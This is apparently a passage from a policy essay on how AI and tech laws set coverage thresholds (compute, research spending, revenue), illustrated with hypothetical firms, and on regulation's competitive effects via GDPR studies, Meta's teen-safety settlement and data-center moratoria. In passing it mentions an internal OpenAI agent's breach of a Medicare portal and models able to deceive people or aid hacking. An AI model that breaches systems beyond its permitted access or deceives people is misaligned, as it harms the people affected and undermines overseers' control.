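| Training compute | 10^26 FLOP | No | Yes | No |
| Annual revenue | $500 million | Yes | No | Yes |
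| AI research spending | $1 billion a year | No | No | No |
| Monthly users | 45 million | Yes | No | No |
| Power at one site | 20 megawatts | Yes | No | Yes |

None of the five criteria covers both Plaza, whose feed may keep teenagers awake, and Spark, whose model might help someone break into a hospital's computers. This is a problem only for a law meant to deal with both, since a notification curfew would be pointless at Spark and testing for hacking ability would find little at Plaza. A revenue threshold alone also covers Hangar, which has no model to test.

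The power threshold affects Spark indirectly. If a moratorium stops Hangar from expanding, Spark may have to wait for chips, however safe its model is. The research threshold would cover Spark if lawmakers lowered it to $500 million, so the level of a threshold matters as much as what it measures.

### Regulating the developer instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a law on frontier AI should base its coverage on the company rather than on training compute, in a proposal they wrote before Ball joined the White House science office. One of their objections is now widely accepted, that training compute is a poor guide to what a model can do. They also show how hard training compute is to count.

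Training runs often fail and restart from an earlier point, so lawmakers who set a computing threshold have to decide whether the repeated work counts twice. If models one day keep learning after release, the law might have to count all the computing used to run them. It is harder to decide how to treat a developer that uses a regulated model to discover a more efficient design and then trains a new model below the threshold. States could answer these questions differently, so the same model might be covered in one state but not in another. Developers would also have a reason to keep their models just below the threshold, which would give regulators a reason to audit how they train.

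Covering developers based on their models' dangerous abilities would avoid the counting but create a worse incentive. A developer would come under the law if it discovered that its model could deceive people or help build a weapon, so it would be better off not testing for these abilities.

Ball and Ramakrishnan instead draft a trigger based on spending. It covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research in the previous calendar year or plans to do so in the current one. The research must be aimed at models that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as a typical person, so Plaza's work on ranking videos would not count. They offer the $1 billion figure as an illustration, and say a law could count only spending on compute or combine a spending test with a compute test.

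Supporters of a trigger based on company spending expect it to need fewer updates, because the list of leading companies changes more slowly than the models do. Legislators without a technical background can also follow a company's spending more easily than its training methods. American law already makes a similar distinction between drugs and banks. Regulators approve each drug because it usually stays as safe as it was when it left the factory. But they supervise the bank behind a financial product, since bad management can quickly make a safe product risky.

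Once the trigger applies, the duties could cover conduct that has little to do with any one model. A developer might guard a powerful algorithm so poorly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might use a model only internally, to trade on financial markets, or run hundreds of small models together. Two models could also be more dangerous together than apart, such as a capable agent and a weaker model that knows how to make a biological weapon. OpenAI's breach of the Medicare portal is a real example, since it involved an internal agent that no customer could use.

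Company-wide duties would also change reporting. A law that requires a report for each new model has to define "new," which is difficult when developers constantly adjust and recombine existing models. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a covered company report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it has found. It would also report before any decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a serious risk. They think some disclosure is clearly justified but take no position on stronger measures, which could range from a chief risk officer who reports to the board to the constant inspections that nuclear plants receive.

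A company could try to avoid the $1 billion trigger by dividing $1.5 billion of research among three subsidiaries. Banking regulators already deal with this tactic by counting companies under common control together, and so few developers could reach $1 billion that a sudden reorganization would be obvious. This answer is convincing for subsidiaries, but less so if a developer buys research from an independent company or licenses a finished model, because the two companies are not under common control.

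Spark poses a more serious problem because it has a frontier model but the trigger doesn't cover it. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that entity-based regulation may be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to many developers behind the frontier. They write that "we do not have any very good answer" on how to regulate those developers. They suggest a second set of rules if there are few enough developers, and heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure if there are too many. DeepSeek cheaply copied reasoning skills into a small model, which suggests that lawmakers may need an answer soon. Letting a regulator designate a smaller company after tests show that its model is dangerous would partially solve the problem, but it would also bring back some of the incentive not to look for dangerous abilities.

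### Andreessen Horowitz's case for revenue

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wants lawmakers to use revenue to decide which companies are covered. Appenzeller and Perault (2025), in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, argue that thresholds based on compute and training cost catch startups they were meant to spare. Several companies now often contribute to one model. If one developer spends $40 million on pre-training and another spends $10 million fine-tuning the result, it isn't clear whether the second has a $10 million model or a $50 million one.

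In their real example, DeepSeek used its own reasoning model to improve one of Meta's Llama models. They estimate that the last round of training cost less than $1,000, but that all the research behind it at both companies might have cost $1 billion. They estimate that as much as 90 percent of the cost of developing a model comes before the final training run. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, Spark's final run would have cost about $140 million. If that was a tenth of the total, Spark would have had to spend $1.4 billion, enough to cross Ball and Ramakrishnan's line if spent in one year. But Spark can spend less because it builds on open models and methods that others paid for.

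Appenzeller also objects that a fixed compute threshold becomes stricter as chips improve. In a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, he calls any such threshold "a time bomb" and says AI chips have become a thousand times faster in ten years. By his figures, one current Nvidia chip would need about 800 years at full speed to reach 10^26 operations, and a chip a thousand times faster would need less than ten months. This is a good reason to make a compute threshold easy to update, but a weaker reason to abandon it.

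A company with revenue has customers and can probably afford lawyers. Accountants already calculate revenue, and a company can't easily hide it from investors. But revenue is a poor measure of danger. Appenzeller himself says that a couple of PhD students can sometimes raise more than $100 million, enough to train a model that some people would call frontier. Such a company could go years without meaningful revenue.

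The proposed revenue thresholds widen this gap. Appenzeller and Perault criticize a Colorado proposal with a $5 million threshold and speak more favorably of a Texas proposal with a $100 billion threshold. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was about $13 billion, so the Texas threshold would have exempted both OpenAI and Anthropic, and a frontier law would have covered mainly Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

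Andreessen Horowitz would profit if lawmakers exempted well-funded laboratories without much revenue. Appenzeller invests in AI startups and attends their board meetings. In July 2025 the firm led a $2 billion investment in Thinking Machines Lab, which had not yet released a product. It also helped fund Leading the Future, a political group launched that August to oppose strict AI laws. The firm's point about shared development is right despite its financial interest.

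### Compute and revenue together in California

SB 53 uses both compute and revenue as triggers. Developers above its compute threshold have basic reporting duties, and those that also exceed $500 million in revenue have heavier ones, including publishing a safety framework. The law counts the revenue of a company and its affiliates together, so a developer cannot stay under the revenue threshold simply by splitting its business among affiliates.

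California would therefore require Spark to publish model reports but not a framework, and would not cover Plaza or Hangar. This sensibly limits Spark's costs, but it is odd as a safety rule because Spark's model could be as dangerous as one from a company with 20 times its revenue. If Spark became popular, the heavier duties would start to apply at about the time it could easily afford them.

a16z complains that the law could put a young company with a $500 million revenue run rate, reached after about 15 months, in the same category as Google. That overstates the problem. Run rate is recent revenue projected over a full year, while SB 53 counts actual revenue from the previous calendar year. If a startup's run rate rose steadily from zero to $500 million during its first calendar year, it would have earned only about $250 million. It would also need a model above the compute line. However,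 SB 53 counts the original training run as well as later fine-tuning, so a startup that adapted someone else's very large open model might cross that line with little training of its own.

### What the GDPR did to competition

People who oppose regulation often say it protects large companies, which can spread the fixed cost of compliance over more sales. For example, a $1 million compliance program would take 2 percent of the revenue of a company that earns $50 million a year, but only 0.0005 percent of Meta's. The GDPR provides the best evidence on how much this difference matters, because most of its duties apply to companies of every size.

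Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found that a week after the GDPR took effect in Europe, concentration among the outside technology companies that websites use had risen by 17 percent, mainly because Google and Facebook gained share as websites dropped smaller companies. They measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each company's percentage share. If three companies have 50, 30 and 20 percent of a market, the index is 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. If websites drop the smallest, the others' shares become 62.5 and 37.5 percent and the index rises to about 5,313, even though neither has gained a customer.

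The overall increase had disappeared by the end of 2018, but it persisted among advertising companies, which regulators were watching most closely. *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert and colleagues, 2022) followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before the GDPR until six months after it. Almost every technology provider lost business, but Google lost relatively less and increased its share of advertising and analytics.

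The evidence on new products looks worse for the GDPR. Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the law led about a third of the apps to leave and that new app releases fell by half in the following quarters. In their model of the market, the GDPR lowers both app use and consumer benefit by about a third in the long run. Most of the apps that left had few users. The larger loss in the model comes from apps that developers never released, because nobody can tell in advance which new app will become popular.

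That estimate is less certain than the website results. The Play Store is global, so the researchers had no comparable group of apps that the GDPR did not affect. In August 2018, Google began requiring new apps to support a recent version of Android, which could also have discouraged some developers.

Other studies suggest that the damage was uneven. In *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2024), Frey and Presidente compared companies with more and less exposure to European customers. Profits fell by about 8 percent at the exposed companies and by nearly twice as much at small technology companies, while large technology companies were hardly affected. But Lefrere and colleagues found little effect on how much content European news and media websites produced. *Before and After GDPR* (Kollnig and colleagues, 2021), which examined nearly 2 million Android apps, found that a few large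 companies dominated tracking both before and after the law.

Together, the studies support the claim that a privacy rule that covers every company can help the largest ones, at least for a while. They don't test a rule that exempts small companies. The Digital Markets Act applies only to gatekeepers, so a startup pays nothing to comply and may gain customers from a rival that has to comply.

### The cost of complying with AI laws

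The best-known estimate of compliance costs for AI comes from a 2021 study for the European Commission by Renda and colleagues. It covers companies that supply AI for uses the EU AI Act treats as high-risk, such as hiring. A company without a quality-management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,400 a year to maintain it. For a company with €2 million in annual revenue, the midpoint of the setup range is 13 percent of that revenue. These estimates predate the law, and many suppliers already have such a system.

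Frontier AI laws are too recent for good measurements of their effect on competition. Appenzeller plausibly says that a single impact report would substantially slow an AI startup of perhaps seven people, but SB 53 would require nothing from such a company unless it trained a frontier model. If Spark hired ten people to comply, at $300,000 each, the $3 million would equal 10 percent of its revenue but only 0.5 percent of its research spending. Because Spark can raise $600 million a year for research, it can probably afford the staff to write a safety report. Delay may hurt it more than the expense of staff, especially if a government has to approve each release, because Google could rely on income from its other products while it waited.

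The companies' behavior suggests that incumbents don't always welcome regulation. Anthropic, which already published a safety framework, endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Andreessen Horowitz's political group, which opposes such laws.

### Meta's terms for its rivals

A lawsuit can have the opposite effect on competition from a general rule, because only the defendant pays. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, reports that besides the child-safety case, New Mexico has won a $25 billion judgment against Meta in a data-privacy case. YouTube and TikTok owe none of it. In the multistate settlement, Meta tried to avoid being the only company affected again.

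Meta's public argument is about safety. Its *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) says that teenagers who reach a limit on one app "simply move to another." Researchers said in Spangler's *TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat need to sign on to teen-use deal by Meta* (2026) that the settlement would be effective only if the other platforms joined. There is good evidence that people switch. In November 2025 a federal judge rejected the US government's claim that Meta had an illegal monopoly, partly because users readily moved between TikTok, YouTube and Meta's own apps.

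Meta also loses money when teenagers switch to other apps. Suppose the two-hour limit cuts the time 1 million teenagers spend on Meta's apps by an hour a day each, and they spend half of that hour on TikTok instead. At the $0.002 a minute used in earlier examples, Meta would lose $43.8 million a year and TikTok would gain $21.9 million. Rossini (2026) points out in *Meta's $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax* that similar limits on Meta's competitors would keep it from bearing such costs alone.

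AEI's *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General over Alleged Harms* reports that some critics call this "regulatory capture via litigation." The payments make that charge less convincing. If YouTube and TikTok join, Meta owes an extra $5.3 billion, or about $530 million a year over a decade, and its stricter time limit and overnight block last ten years instead of five. In the example, about 12 million teenagers would have to lose an hour a day before Meta's lost revenue matched the extra payment, and Meta would recover only part of that revenue through its rivals' participation. The terms look more like insurance against permanently losing young users than a cheap way to hurt competitors.

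The effect on the states' incentives is harder to defend. Keller has found no precedent for a company paying officials a bounty to impose rules on its competitors. A month after Meta settled, TikTok reached a similar deal with Alabama. The state receives $116.2 million initially and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle with TikTok. Alabama therefore has a financial incentive to persuade other states to accept TikTok's terms, which Keller considers weak compared with Meta's. The states also had other reasons to act, since more than a dozen attorneys general had sued TikTok in October 2024, long before anyone offered them a bonus.

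The settlement also contains an equal-treatment clause for Meta. According to Bansal and Hendrix, if a state settles comparable claims with another company on more favorable terms, it has to adjust its agreement with Meta to match. Meta might now ask Alabama for the easier terms that TikTok received. The clause also discourages leniency toward other companies, because a state that gave Snap, a much smaller company, more time to build an age-check system might have to give Meta the same extension.

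Under a separate test for newcomers, the rivals' adoption of the limits can stop counting as industry-wide if a similar new app has at least 5 million American teenage users who spend at least 30 minutes a day on it, for four months in a row. Five million is roughly a quarter of Americans aged 13 to 17. A new social network could grow quite large before it threatened the arrangement, and could attract teenagers in the meantime by having no time limit. Once it passed the test, Meta could argue for a return to the looser limits, and the states would have a strong reason to bring the newcomer under the same rules. An app that teenagers used for 20 minutes a day would never meet the test, however popular it became, so the clause gives developers some reason to build a less absorbing product.

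If Meta, YouTube and TikTok had privately agreed to limit how long teenagers could use their apps, antitrust lawyers would have called the agreement a restriction on output. A public agreement that state officials negotiated and a judge approved is much easier to justify. But a law applying the same limits to every large platform would protect teenagers just as well, without making a state's income depend on which companies sign.

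### Scarce data centers

A limit on new data centers can help companies that already own them, as Depp argues. Suppose Hangar charges $150 a month for each kilowatt of its 500 megawatts, and customers rent all of it. It then earns

500,000 × $150 × 12 = $900 million a year.

If a moratorium reduced supply enough to raise rents by 20 percent, Hangar would earn another $180 million without building anything. Spark, which rents 20 megawatts, would pay $43.2 million a year instead of $36 million. Plaza owns its data center, so its costs would stay the same while costs rose for competitors that rent.

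Singapore's experience is consistent with this. By 2023, after its pause on new data centers, less than 2 percent of its data center space was vacant and rents were among the highest in the world, according to the property company CBRE. Singapore is also short of land, which would have kept rents high anyway. When the government began allowing new projects again, it chose four proposals that year for a total of about 80 megawatts. The winners included Microsoft, the data center company Equinix, and a partnership involving TikTok's owner, ByteDance, and a startup would have struggled to compete with any of them.

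The American pauses probably don't have this effect yet, because developers can still build in other states. But under a national moratorium, Spark could do little except pay more or move its work abroad. The Sanders bill would ban upgrades as well as new buildings, which would reduce the owners' advantage somewhat. Plaza and Hangar couldn't expand their current sites, though they would still control most of the existing computing power.

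Lawmakers who want a pause could limit the windfall. A state could auction its remaining permits so that the public receives some of the value created by their scarcity. It could also reserve part of the capacity for companies that don't already own a large data center.
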